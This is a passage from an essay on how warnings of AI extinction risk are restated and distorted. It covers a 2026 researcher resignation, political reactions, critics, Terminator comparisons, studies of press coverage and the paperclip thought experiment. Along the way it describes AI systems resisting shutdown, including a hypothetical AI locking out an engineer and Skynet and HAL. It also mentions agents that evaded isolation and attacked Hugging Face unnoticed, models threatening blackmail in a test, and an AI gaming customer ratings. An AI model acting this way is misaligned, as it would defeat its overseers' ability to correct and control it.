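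The next day Evan Hubinger replied. He leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the reply in full in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and said that senior employees were generally more worried.

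The opening post had drawn 169 million views by 13 September, by paddo's count. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares it with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's, from OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, from Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million in two days. Lichtenberg also lists an open letter of July 2026 among the warnings that did not have the same effect, but gives no view count for it. In the letter, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

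The view counts don't show that the blunt version did better because it was blunt. The post with 169 million views is the one about gambling with lives, and the line about killing us all came two posts later. Leike's best-known complaint, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", was about a company's priorities, so it wasn't a milder version of the same warning. Circumstances had also changed by September 2026. Americans had turned against data centres that spring, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. This time colleagues also confirmed the story, which paddo thinks was decisive. Coxon himself attributed the difference to timing.

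The first reactions were mostly alarm rather than ridicule. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) reports that the investor Bill Ackman found the post worrying and that the writer Alex Berenson wanted a global commission. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called it "scary as hell". Fortune (2026) reported that Bernie Sanders, an independent already working on a bill to pause AI development, told his followers that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. A former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. On 13 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", although Amodei wanted to slow development and Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban.

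### Trump's posts and Johnson's explanation

Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* had already suggested that the uproar was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the coming elections and competition from freely available AI models. On Monday 14 September, Trump made a similar claim on his own network, Truth Social. In the first post quoted in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, he called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax no different from the Russia investigation and his two impeachments.

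In another post, Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and described the hoax as the claim that AI would wreck the planet and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" to dispose of everyone, an image that newspapers repeated. Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'* prints the post in full, along with others in which he likened the warning to those about climate change, promised that AI would be the greatest economic engine in history, and hinted that the people behind the warnings worked for America's enemies. He also called the affair a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". (Basu dates that post to the Monday, Truthout to the day before.) The same day he phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles and assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

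On Tuesday reporters asked House Speaker Mike Johnson what President Trump had meant. Johnson said that everyone had seen this film before: somebody creates a catastrophe, the media get worked up, and "everybody says we're all … going to be dead in 10 years". He said Trump's point was that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years. That's a hoax."

| | Coxon and Hubinger | Trump | Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
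| Probability | AI "could" kill everyone; above 10%, in Hubinger's estimate | AI "is going to" destroy the world | We are all "going to be dead" |
| Date | End of the decade (Coxon); within ten years (Hubinger) | None | Ten years |
| Condition | Companies keep racing to build systems they don't know how to align | None | None |
| Mechanism | Superhuman systems hack what they like and acquire power and resources | Robots march into cities | None |
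| Remedy | Agreements on pace, perhaps a temporary ban on improving models | None | None |

Trump ridiculed the warning but described some of it accurately. The warning is that AI might destroy humanity, and "taking over" is a fair short description of how. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in the week Coxon resigned, wrote that without better alignment he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence. Johnson's ten years match Hubinger's decade. A defender who accused opponents of inventing the extinction claim would be wrong and would look evasive.

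Coxon also contributed to the simplification. His famous sentence gives no mechanism or remedy because he put those in other posts, so anyone who saw it alone got a warning with nothing to do about it. A second Fortune (2026) article described the thread as one more doomsday post that leaves the public "unsure what to do next". That is a little unfair, since the sixth post proposes an agreement between AI companies, though ordinary readers can't make such an agreement themselves.

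Sympathetic retellings lost hedges too. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* carefully warns readers that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event, and that many serious researchers put it far lower. Yet it restates Hubinger's "not clearly on track" to a plan as "not on a path to finding one". The Hindustan Times reported the claim about the end of the decade as Coxon's own, though he was describing his colleagues' beliefs. These changes support the premise that others will restate a warning in forms its authors don't control, even without considering Trump.

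People can misunderstand a warning even when its number is repeated accurately. According to Axios, researchers may use a figure like 10 per cent to express enormous uncertainty about something that has never happened. Outsiders hear it as they would a warning that the next generation of airliners had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

### Caricature or disagreement

Critics often complain that believers treat every objection as a misunderstanding. To help avoid this, believers can replace the critic's statement of their view with the careful version, including its probability, conditions, mechanism and remedy, and check whether his objection still applies. If it doesn't, he has refuted a caricature, but if it does, he disagrees with the real argument and somebody has to answer him, however rude he is.

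The careful version of the warning is roughly this: some of the people building AI put the chance above one in ten that, within a decade, companies racing each other will build systems they cannot control and that these will kill everyone; slowing down together would make this less likely.

Johnson's objection then disappears, because somebody who puts extinction at 12 per cent also thinks there is an 88 per cent chance that we will not all be dead in ten years, and Johnson could agree with that forecast. If he was answering a weak man rather than a straw man, the nearest candidate is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. But even that title is conditional and gives no date.

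Trump's argument about marching robots also fails once the exchange is made. The word "hoax" is harder to classify because it accuses people of saying what they know to be false. That accusation can be made against any wording, and supporting it requires evidence of what those people believe. Trump's other argument, which Basu reports, is that a slowdown would squander America's lead over China. This one still holds after the exchange, because it applies fully to the temporary ban that Coxon raised, but it is an objection to the remedy and doesn't address how dangerous AI is.

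Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, told Fox News the same week that the fear was "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". Townhall (2026) quotes him as saying that effective altruists, who in his view dominate the culture of the AI companies, had prophesied since the early 2000s "that AI will end humanity", and that the prophecies had "no rooting in a technical reality". The careful version of the warning is not a prophecy, so the first charge does not apply to it. The second would be a serious objection to any version, but his only support for it is that the belief is older than the technology. That does not show the belief lacks a technical basis, since an engineer can foresee a weakness in a dam before anybody builds it.

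By then there were also technical events to discuss. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal recounts how OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found ways to communicate and attacked Hugging Face. According to Singal, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. The incident is evidence about whether companies can control such systems, though it is a long way from extinction. Sankar's remarks do contain a fair question about the number. Researchers who share a social circle and a philosophy may share the same mistakes, and if so, ten of them saying "10 per cent" is weaker evidence than ten independent estimates.

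### The charge that warnings are marketing

Another suspicion is that AI companies frighten the public on purpose, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes a version of this argument in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025). He writes that companies training large models have pushed governments to heavily regulate their competitors, including those that release models openly, and that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers to attract investors. Hubinger's reply drew the same suspicion because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. According to Axios, people widely took the reply for either a public-relations disaster or deliberate "fear marketing".

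The charge passes the test, because a sober estimate advertises a product's power at least as well as a wild one. Coxon expected the charge and wrote in his thread that this was "not a marketing stunt". In Axios' *Scoop* he explains that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gains nothing if the company's value rises, though he still owns a stake in OpenAI. Sceptics also noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive with him 18 minutes before the thread and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared it within a quarter of an hour. The timing shows that he planned his publicity, as most people with an announcement do, but not that he disbelieved what he said.

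Hubinger's reply would be odd advertising, because a company about to sell shares does not usually want its head of alignment to tell investors that it lacks a plan for controlling its future products. If Sankar is right that people held this belief in the early 2000s, they did not invent it to sell products that didn't exist. The theory that the fear is a sales technique also fits badly with the theory that it is a religion. Still, sincere people can find their beliefs convenient, and a company can promote its most worried employees for bad reasons.

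Trump also asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own firms. Ng's answer is that the rules would hurt rivals more. Readers of Newport's blog argued over this. One thought that the capital needed already shuts out most competitors, so regulation would add little to that barrier. Another replied that smaller firms would also have to pay for an expensive legal department.

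Whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on the motives of the people warning about it. But the only evidence in Coxon's best-known sentence is what insiders believe, so readers who have seen only that sentence are right to ask what the insiders stand to gain. Readers don't have to rely on his honesty in the same way to assess the mechanism in his second post, because outsiders can check it against what AI systems do.

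### Critics of the careful version

Several of the best-informed critics know the careful version of the warning and reject it, so distortion can't explain all of the disbelief. Better wording might win over only the critics who are attacking a caricature.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in Prospect that the real objection "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He thinks the AI industry has spent years presenting its engineers as men whose inventions only they can understand, so journalists assume that an engineer who announces a danger must know best. When the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", Ball writes, a BBC presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who says that the news puts critical voices in a "sceptics box" and that society needs many kinds of expertise to counter the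 companies' power. He also quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy and warns against building regulation around "a future fantasy" while neglecting the technology already in use.

An insider's estimate of exactly 10 per cent, with every hedge in place, would bother Ball as much as a wild one, and perhaps more, because it sounds scientific, so his objection doesn't depend on marching robots. He also argues that "artificial general intelligence" is an arbitrary bundle of whatever abilities the industry can build and sell, and that the great successes have come from models that do one thing well. He is less convincing when he traces the fear to the industry's publicity. Ball himself says that Nick Bostrom was making the case in a book in 2014, and that Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. Both facts suggest that the idea doesn't depend on that publicity. Showing that journalists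 are too deferential gives a reason to look for better evidence than an engineer's word, but not a reason to think the engineer is wrong.

Newport caricatures the warning and answers it in the same article. Hubinger described a risk, but Newport's title calls it a threat to kill billions. Newport then says that Anthropic's staff believe they "likely can't prevent" the disaster, although Hubinger had said only that the chance was above 10 per cent. But Newport also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, because their abilities are too uneven. He thinks the real danger is one narrow kind of system, an agent with hacking tools and few safety checks that runs for days without supervision. He proposes that companies stop building such agents, which he says they could do with almost no loss of revenue. This is a different account of what could go wrong, with its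 own remedy, and it applies directly to the careful version of the warning. The test therefore works better when applied to individual statements than to a writer as a whole.

### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker has rejected the argument for years. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that its supporters build "a chain of abstract reasoning, throwing in one dubious assumption after another". More hedges would not have answered that complaint. If each of five steps is only 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 17 per cent likely (0.7⁵), and at 50 per cent a step it is about 3 per cent likely. People who accept that every step is possible can still disagree about whether the result is an emergency.

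In September 2026 Alexander, who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 20 per cent, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and explained his reasons in an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染"AI 末日"无助于应对风险*, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, but he rejects the argument that these dangers lead to extinction and thinks that dramatising doom does nothing to reduce them.

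In his reply, Alexander quotes the first of Pinker's four arguments, which is that the scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through "dull humans" and clever ones to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". Pinker argues that real intelligent systems are good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

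Alexander answers that he needs no theory of intelligence, only the observation that each generation of models has been better than the last at almost everything. He cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the differences between models' scores on tests as varied as grammar and programming. He also recalls a spoof paper that claimed to prove that machines could never be larger than people because size has many dimensions (a snake is long but not tall), even though a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person.

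The word "omniscience" fails the test because Alexander's argument requires a system that outperforms people, not one that knows everything. The rest of Pinker's point passes, since a system far cleverer than any scientist might still have to wait for experimental results, and rising test scores don't show how much that would slow it down.

Pinker's other main objection, as IT之家 reports it, is that stories such as the "paperclip maximiser" rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. In that thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips sacrifices humanity to make more of them. Singal notes that people who use the story mean it to show that an AI could do harm without malice. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off would be useful for almost any goal, so a machine might fight for them without wanting power for its own sake. Pinker finds it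 strange to assume that a system would pursue one goal so single-mindedly. This is a disagreement about how future systems will behave, so a more careful press release would not resolve it.

Alexander is much angrier than this summary suggests. He calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and says he would have liked to read Pinker's posts back to him on a stage. Pinker denies making personal attacks and says his main contribution has been reasoned argument. The two are closer on practical measures. Pinker wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control, and Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow development down.

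## The comparison with science fiction

Journalists had been illustrating warnings about AI with killer robots for more than ten years before Trump used marching robots in his "hoax" posts. They often chose pictures from the *Terminator* films. In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, an American defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends armed robots with metal skeletons after the survivors. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a robot that travels back in time to kill the mother of the human resistance's future leader.

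Several well-known people who warn about AI think the comparison with science fiction makes their concerns look silly. Some researchers also believe the press frightens the public by covering AI mainly as a menace.

### Films in the warnings of 2014

In 2014 the people issuing the warnings brought up films themselves. The physicist Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, wrote an article for the Independent with two colleagues. They began with *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas, and wrote that it was "tempting to dismiss the notion of highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction", but that doing so could be "our worst mistake in history". The newspaper's headline opened with only Hawking's name, the most famous of the four.

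That June, Elon Musk told CNBC that he had invested in two AI companies to keep an eye on a technology he thought might be dangerous. When an interviewer asked how it could be dangerous, he replied, "There have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator." Fortune (2017) was still quoting the remark three years later. Musk added that the people in the film "didn't expect" what their machine did, which is close to what worries researchers, but he didn't finish the thought. When the interviewer suggested escaping to Mars, he said the AI would chase people there "pretty quickly".

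In October, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) opened with HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Skynet, and the machines from *The Matrix*, then told readers that Musk thought such stories might come true. The spam filter in the title illustrates the risk better than any of the three, because it is a program with a dull task and no hostility toward people.

In December the BBC asked Hawking about the new version of his communication system, which used a basic form of AI. He said this simple AI had been very useful, but that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". BBC News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports this accurately in its headline and doesn't mention the Terminator. The news agency AFP summarised Hawking's fear in a story carried by Space Daily (2014), and added that it was "a scenario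 like that envisaged in the 'Terminator' movies". A reader could easily think Hawking made the comparison himself.

### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that tries to prevent threats to humanity's survival. In the first days of 2015 it gathered about 70 researchers at a hotel in Puerto Rico to discuss AI safety, with no reporters present. On 11 January it published an open letter. Most of the letter, which appears in full in the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), describes progress in speech recognition, driverless cars and similar fields. The signatories wrote that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and that researchers should learn to gain its benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended "expanded research" to make AI systems reliable and useful, and added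 that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or killer robots.

The next day's headlines were more dramatic. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) began with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though Statt said this was decades away. *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity* (Gorey, 2015) appeared under a picture of a Terminator. Gorey admitted that the institute had not put things "in such dramatic terms", but then credited it with wanting more regulation, which the letter doesn't request. According to a picture caption at IFLScience, leading thinkers wanted action now "to prevent the creation of terminators".

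BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* was the least colourful headline and the most misleading. It nearly reversed the letter's recommendation, since the signatories had asked for more research of a particular kind and had not promised to hold any back. The article itself was much milder and described a pledge to make sure that AI research benefits mankind.

Other editors used none of this. AFP's story on the letter was titled *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), and another outlet ran CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*. Both groups of journalists worked from the same short text, so the letter's wording did not force anyone to write about the end of humanity. It did not prevent this either, which supports the premise that others will restate a warning in ways its authors do not control.

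Within days, two people behind the letter complained about the press coverage. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, said the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence, and AI taking over", which was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned that a mortgage company's software might break privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence.

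However, the institute's interest in catastrophe was real. A research document attached to the letter had a section on superintelligence, and the signatories included Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as well as Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory. People with such different views could presumably agree only on mild wording. The Popular Science article called the BBC headline a "falsehood" and the letter "a pretty bloodless affair". Its author then had to add an update, because Musk had given the institute $10 million and warned of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The author admitted having "underplayed" how much the institute wanted to act on superintelligence. The letter did not show the full extent of its organisers' fears, which Gorey's headline presented as the letter's contents.

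### Malice, consciousness and metal bodies

One of the letter's organisers, a physicist, complained in the online magazine Edge that many journalists seemed "incapable of writing an AI-article without a picture of a gun-toting robot". Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that everyone on all sides was annoyed with journalists who insisted on putting a Terminator on every article.

They object mainly to the idea of malice. Harris described the worry that machines would "become spontaneously malicious" as a "cartoon fear", and Yudkowsky said that nobody sensible expects computer chips to start wanting to hurt people for its own sake. The journalist Kelsey Piper told the podcast *The Weeds* in 2021 that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of those stories will find the whole subject ridiculous.

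The comparison with science fiction also adds consciousness to the warning. Geier described the machines in the films as becoming "sentient" before they decide to wipe people out. A chess program can beat a grandmaster whether or not it has any experiences, and a more capable system could defeat people's attempts to control it without being aware of anything.

The third complaint is that a picture of an armed robot suggests that the danger lies in robots. Software that can break into computers, move money and persuade people does not need a body to be dangerous. The films also show a long war that people have some chance of winning, whereas many researchers expect that a system far more capable than people would win before anyone could organise a resistance.

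These researchers fear a capable system that pursues a goal nobody meant it to have. For example, an AI given the job of keeping a company's computers running might learn to treat every interruption as a failure. An engineer who tried to switch it off would then be an obstacle, and the AI could lock the engineer out without hating anyone, being conscious or having a body.

The differences matter because each picture of the danger suggests a different remedy. If the danger were armed robots, governments could ban them, and if it were hatred, engineers could avoid giving machines emotions. Neither measure would help with an AI that acts to keep its computers running.

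Later in 2015, more than 1,000 researchers signed another open letter, this one asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which The Conversation said were "also known colloquially as 'killer robots'". Musk and Hawking signed both letters. A robot with a gun is a reasonable illustration for the second, and a reader who saw their names on both could understandably confuse the two.

### The case for the comparison

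In 2022 skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended the comparison in an essay called *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*. The core of the argument is short:

1. People may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves.
2. That AI may not share their goals.
3. These two possibilities make the films' premise plausible, and they are also why researchers worry about real AI.
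4. So when someone asks whether the threat is like the one in *Terminator*, the honest answer is yes, apart from the time travel.

Most of the essay defends the third step, and the best part concerns malice. In the first *Terminator* film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, Skynet, which was built to defend a country, turns on its operators because they notice it is learning very fast and try to shut it down. *The Weeds* had played that clip before Piper answered. HAL 9000 kills astronauts for a similar reason, since they discuss disconnecting it and it believes this would endanger the mission. According to skluug, critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine does give a hateful speech about humanity.

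Skluug is right about the films on this point, and the critics are wrong. Researchers make the same argument when they say that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. The essay is weaker on consciousness. In the second film Skynet becomes "self aware" just before the operators panic, but skluug quotes the line without discussing it.

The essay also argues that denying the comparison sounds evasive. If a speaker says the danger is nothing like *Terminator* and then describes machines that kill everyone, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something. Denying it also doesn't remove the reason people laugh. They find the plot silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it, which is the part the speaker believes.

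Denying the resemblance to science fiction can also distort a warning. Dylan Matthews, who had written the 2013 profile of Jason Trigg, published a Vox article titled *AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier*, based on two scenarios by Paul Christiano. In one of them, AI systems seek "influence", which Matthews took to mean becoming good at persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant control over resources in general, with control of the military as "a central example", and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". He wasn't sure whether the misunderstanding had led to the article's theme or resulted from it. In a comment under skluug's essay, Matthews (evidently) thanks the author and admits that he had not seen the film for a while.

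Finally, skluug thought campaigners were wasting an advantage. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped win political support for tracking asteroids. But astronomers had recently watched a comet hit Jupiter, so the public had a real example as well as two fictional ones. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

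### Objections and concessions

In the essay, skluug anticipated some objections, including that Skynet is not especially clever. skluug replied that the real danger would then be "worse than Terminator", which is no reason to deny the likeness. Commenters raised harder objections, and skluug accepted several of them in a second post.

The original essay called it "fundamentally dishonest" to reject the comparison for fear of sounding crazy. A commenter answered that many messages reach busy people who decide in a moment whether an idea deserves attention. In the commenter's view, the comparison is likely to put off the people who matter most, machine-learning engineers and government advisers, who may even suppose that the speaker got the idea from the film. The commenter also argued that a speaker can stress the differences without lying, since the threat resembles the film in some ways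 and differs in others. In reply, skluug conceded that the accusation was "too idealistic", because whether one thing is like another is highly subjective.

Another commenter pointed out that "AI risk" also covers biased algorithms and mass surveillance, which look nothing like *Terminator*. The second post accepts this too and limits the claim to AI that threatens humanity's survival because its goals are wrong.

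Critics said the films give the impression that danger comes from androids and that people can beat them in a fight. One complained that the films spend three hours undermining the message for every ten minutes they spend conveying it. skluug made the biggest concession in response, calling this "the most glaring hole" in the essay. Someone who hears "yes, like Terminator" will probably picture a robot trampling on skulls, but it would be more useful to picture a group of researchers trying to solve a technical problem.

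By the end, the two sides disagreed mainly about audiences. The commenters were thinking of experts, whom the comparison might embarrass, while the essay was about the general public, whose support governments would need for anything expensive. Neither side had tested its assumption, and one commenter proposed doing so with focus groups.

### How negative is the news about AI?

Garvey and Maskal (2020) coined "Terminator Syndrome" for the belief that negative news, and Terminator pictures in particular, cause public worry about AI. They feared this belief would discourage scientists from talking to journalists or the public. To test the belief, they ran news from 1956 to 2018 through Google's sentiment-analysis software, which scores how positive or negative a text's wording is. They found no support for the claim that coverage was negative.

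Their result concerns wording, so it can't show how often editors used a Terminator picture, which may appear even above a cheerful article about a new product. The result also covers all AI news, most of which has nothing to do with extinction. A small number of frightening articles could shape what people think of AI safety even if the average article were favourable.

Studies that count sources and subjects give a similar picture of the coverage. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, summarises several in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). Nearly 60 per cent of British articles on AI from 2018 were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Canadian researchers found that journalists covered AI mostly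 as business news, with few critical voices. A review of 30 studies found that evaluations of AI were largely positive.

Most of this research predates ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the results since then are less consistent. One analysis of news about generative AI (systems that produce text or images) found the coverage mostly neutral to positive. Another, of 14,752 American articles from 2018 to 2024, found that the tone grew slightly more negative, although coverage of future opportunities also increased. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a worldwide study in which most headlines were neutral, but negative ones outnumbered positive ones. These findings can all be true, since headlines may be more negative than the articles under them.

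Researchers also disagree about how to interpret their counts. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 70,000 headlines and think alarmist language in the news contributes to fear out of proportion to what AI can do. But headlines alone can't show what readers came to believe.

Negative news about AI often isn't about killer robots. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* compares 7,840 articles from American outlets and finds more aversion to AI in liberal-leaning ones, apparently because they worry more that AI will magnify social biases. In the worldwide study, outlets in poorer countries paid less attention to ethics and privacy than those in richer ones. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whom Nielsen cites, finds however that some journalists put extinction first, which she thinks draws attention away from discrimination and environmental damage. She objects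 that they take extinction claims too seriously, whereas Piper and Yudkowsky fear that pictures of robots stop people from taking those claims seriously at all.

A favourable article can still resemble science fiction. Software would score a story about a computer that will soon cure every disease as positive, even though the story resembles a film plot. In interviews for *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, nine of ten researchers in Britain and four of eight in Canada talked about exaggeration in what the public hears about AI. One described a habit of reporting on AI as though "it's from the films".

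The complaint about Terminator pictures is therefore accurate about many articles but probably wrong about the news as a whole. Researchers may overestimate the number of such articles because the worst ones come to mind most easily.

### Killer robots in a survey experiment

In a 2018 study that they summarised for Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether films change opinions about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public.

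Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series on a list of popular science fiction they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the participants answered the questions about films first, which reminded them of killer robots before they gave their opinions. The researchers also tested whether people objected more when the question used the words "killer robots" instead of "autonomous weapons".

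Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the most devoted viewers of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. When participants explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical reasons for not letting machines decide to kill.

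Carpenter had reached a similar conclusion from an earlier survey, in which support for a ban campaign did not change with its name. She thought the weapons themselves frightened people, whatever they were called. The label did seem to affect how the press covered the campaign. Carpenter wrote in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that most of the comparisons with science fiction came from the media and independent bloggers, and few from the campaign groups.

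These results are evidence against the idea that a mention of killer robots easily frightens the public. They are weaker evidence about whether such a mention makes a warning look ridiculous. Young and Carpenter measured opposition to a weapon that everyone accepts could exist, whereas many people doubt that AI could wipe out humanity. The label may also have had little effect because most Americans already know the films. The films may not have caused the difference between devoted viewers and everyone else, since people who choose to watch dozens of films about dangerous machines may already have been worried. Researchers have since tested messages about extinction from AI more directly.

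### A ready-made picture

The evidence that the comparison discredits AI safety is mostly anecdotal, and the anecdotes conflict. In an online discussion of Musk's CNBC interview, one person recalled having dismissed everyone who feared AI as "a loony". The arguments they had heard were easy to refute, for example that AI would be evil, lack emotions or catch a virus. Reading about the paperclip maximiser, which destroys humanity without malice, "radically changed" their mind. The weak arguments had apparently delayed this change by making the good one harder to find.

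But Aryeh Englander, who has often explained AI risk to newcomers, told skluug that the film rarely made the danger seem less plausible to them. He said most people easily separated the time travel and the robots from the core concern, especially if he pointed out the differences at once, and that the film made the danger feel real when it might otherwise have sounded like a curious thought experiment. Englander had repeated many of the usual complaints about Skynet himself before he first watched *Terminator 2*, and was surprised and embarrassed to find Skynet fairly close to the real concerns. However, he was already convinced of the danger and may have misjudged what his listeners thought.

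A film can give people a picture of a technology they have never encountered. In one experiment, psychologists found that people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots than those who watched a different film. But the humanoid robot is the part of *Terminator* that researchers want people to forget.

The comparison probably helps most in conversation, where the speaker can say which part of the film they mean. Describing the scene in which Skynet's operators try to shut it down takes a few seconds and shows why a machine might resist its makers without hating them. Readers who see a metal skull above a headline don't get that explanation.

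## Five AI warnings and what became of them

Film-makers invented the killer robot, but people who warn about AI have also created memorable images, and others have simplified those too. Five well-known cases are a thought experiment about paperclips, OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back a language model, a 2023 magazine article that mentions airstrikes, a 2025 test in which AI models threatened blackmail, and a scenario called "AI 2027".

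A message can change through drift, when people lose details without meaning to, or through spin, when somebody restates it to suit an argument. Sometimes the cause is instead the original wording, which almost anyone would have shortened in the same way.

### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that a superintelligence would not necessarily share human goals. He wrote that its only goal might be something "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In a scenario later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers builds such a machine after making "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and it turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom told readers to expect only "a cartoonish sketch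 of a few selected ideas".

Yudkowsky used the same example on a mailing list in March 2003, and the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits him with mentioning it first. The example was deliberately dull. Paperclips stir up no strong feelings, unlike wars or cancer, and nobody is likely to build a machine to fill the universe with them.

In most retellings, someone orders the machine to make paperclips. In September 2026, Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* described an advanced AI that "was told to produce as many paper clips as possible". Supporters of the cause tell it in much the same way. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, on the website of CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, describes a machine programmed to get as many paperclips as it can, and ends: "'Harmless' goal,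 bad programming, end of the human race."

Yudkowsky complained in October 2022 that this was the wrong lesson. In the version he says he intended, the builders don't ask for paperclips but try to give the AI a useful goal, and its training leaves it with a different one that people would find worthless. Researchers call this a failure of inner alignment, whereas choosing the wrong goal to give an AI is a failure of outer alignment.

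For example, suppose a company trains an AI to help customers and rewards it for high ratings. If the AI learns to pester people until they give five stars, the company has rewarded the wrong thing, which is an outer failure. An inner failure could happen even if ratings were a good measure of help. The AI might learn to pursue something that merely accompanied high ratings in training, such as customers typing "thanks". Once it was powerful enough, it might fill the world's computers with the word "thanks", and it would no longer need customers to do so.

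A company could fix the first problem by choosing a better measure, but not the second, where the measure was already good. The popular version of the paperclip story therefore draws attention to the easier problem. It also invites the obvious objection that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would understand what its owner meant. That objection doesn't work against Yudkowsky's version, in which the machine may understand its owner perfectly and not care.

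To avoid the confusion, the Alignment Forum renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer", after tiny molecular shapes that nobody would ask for. The disadvantage is that people new to the term have to ask what a squiggle is.

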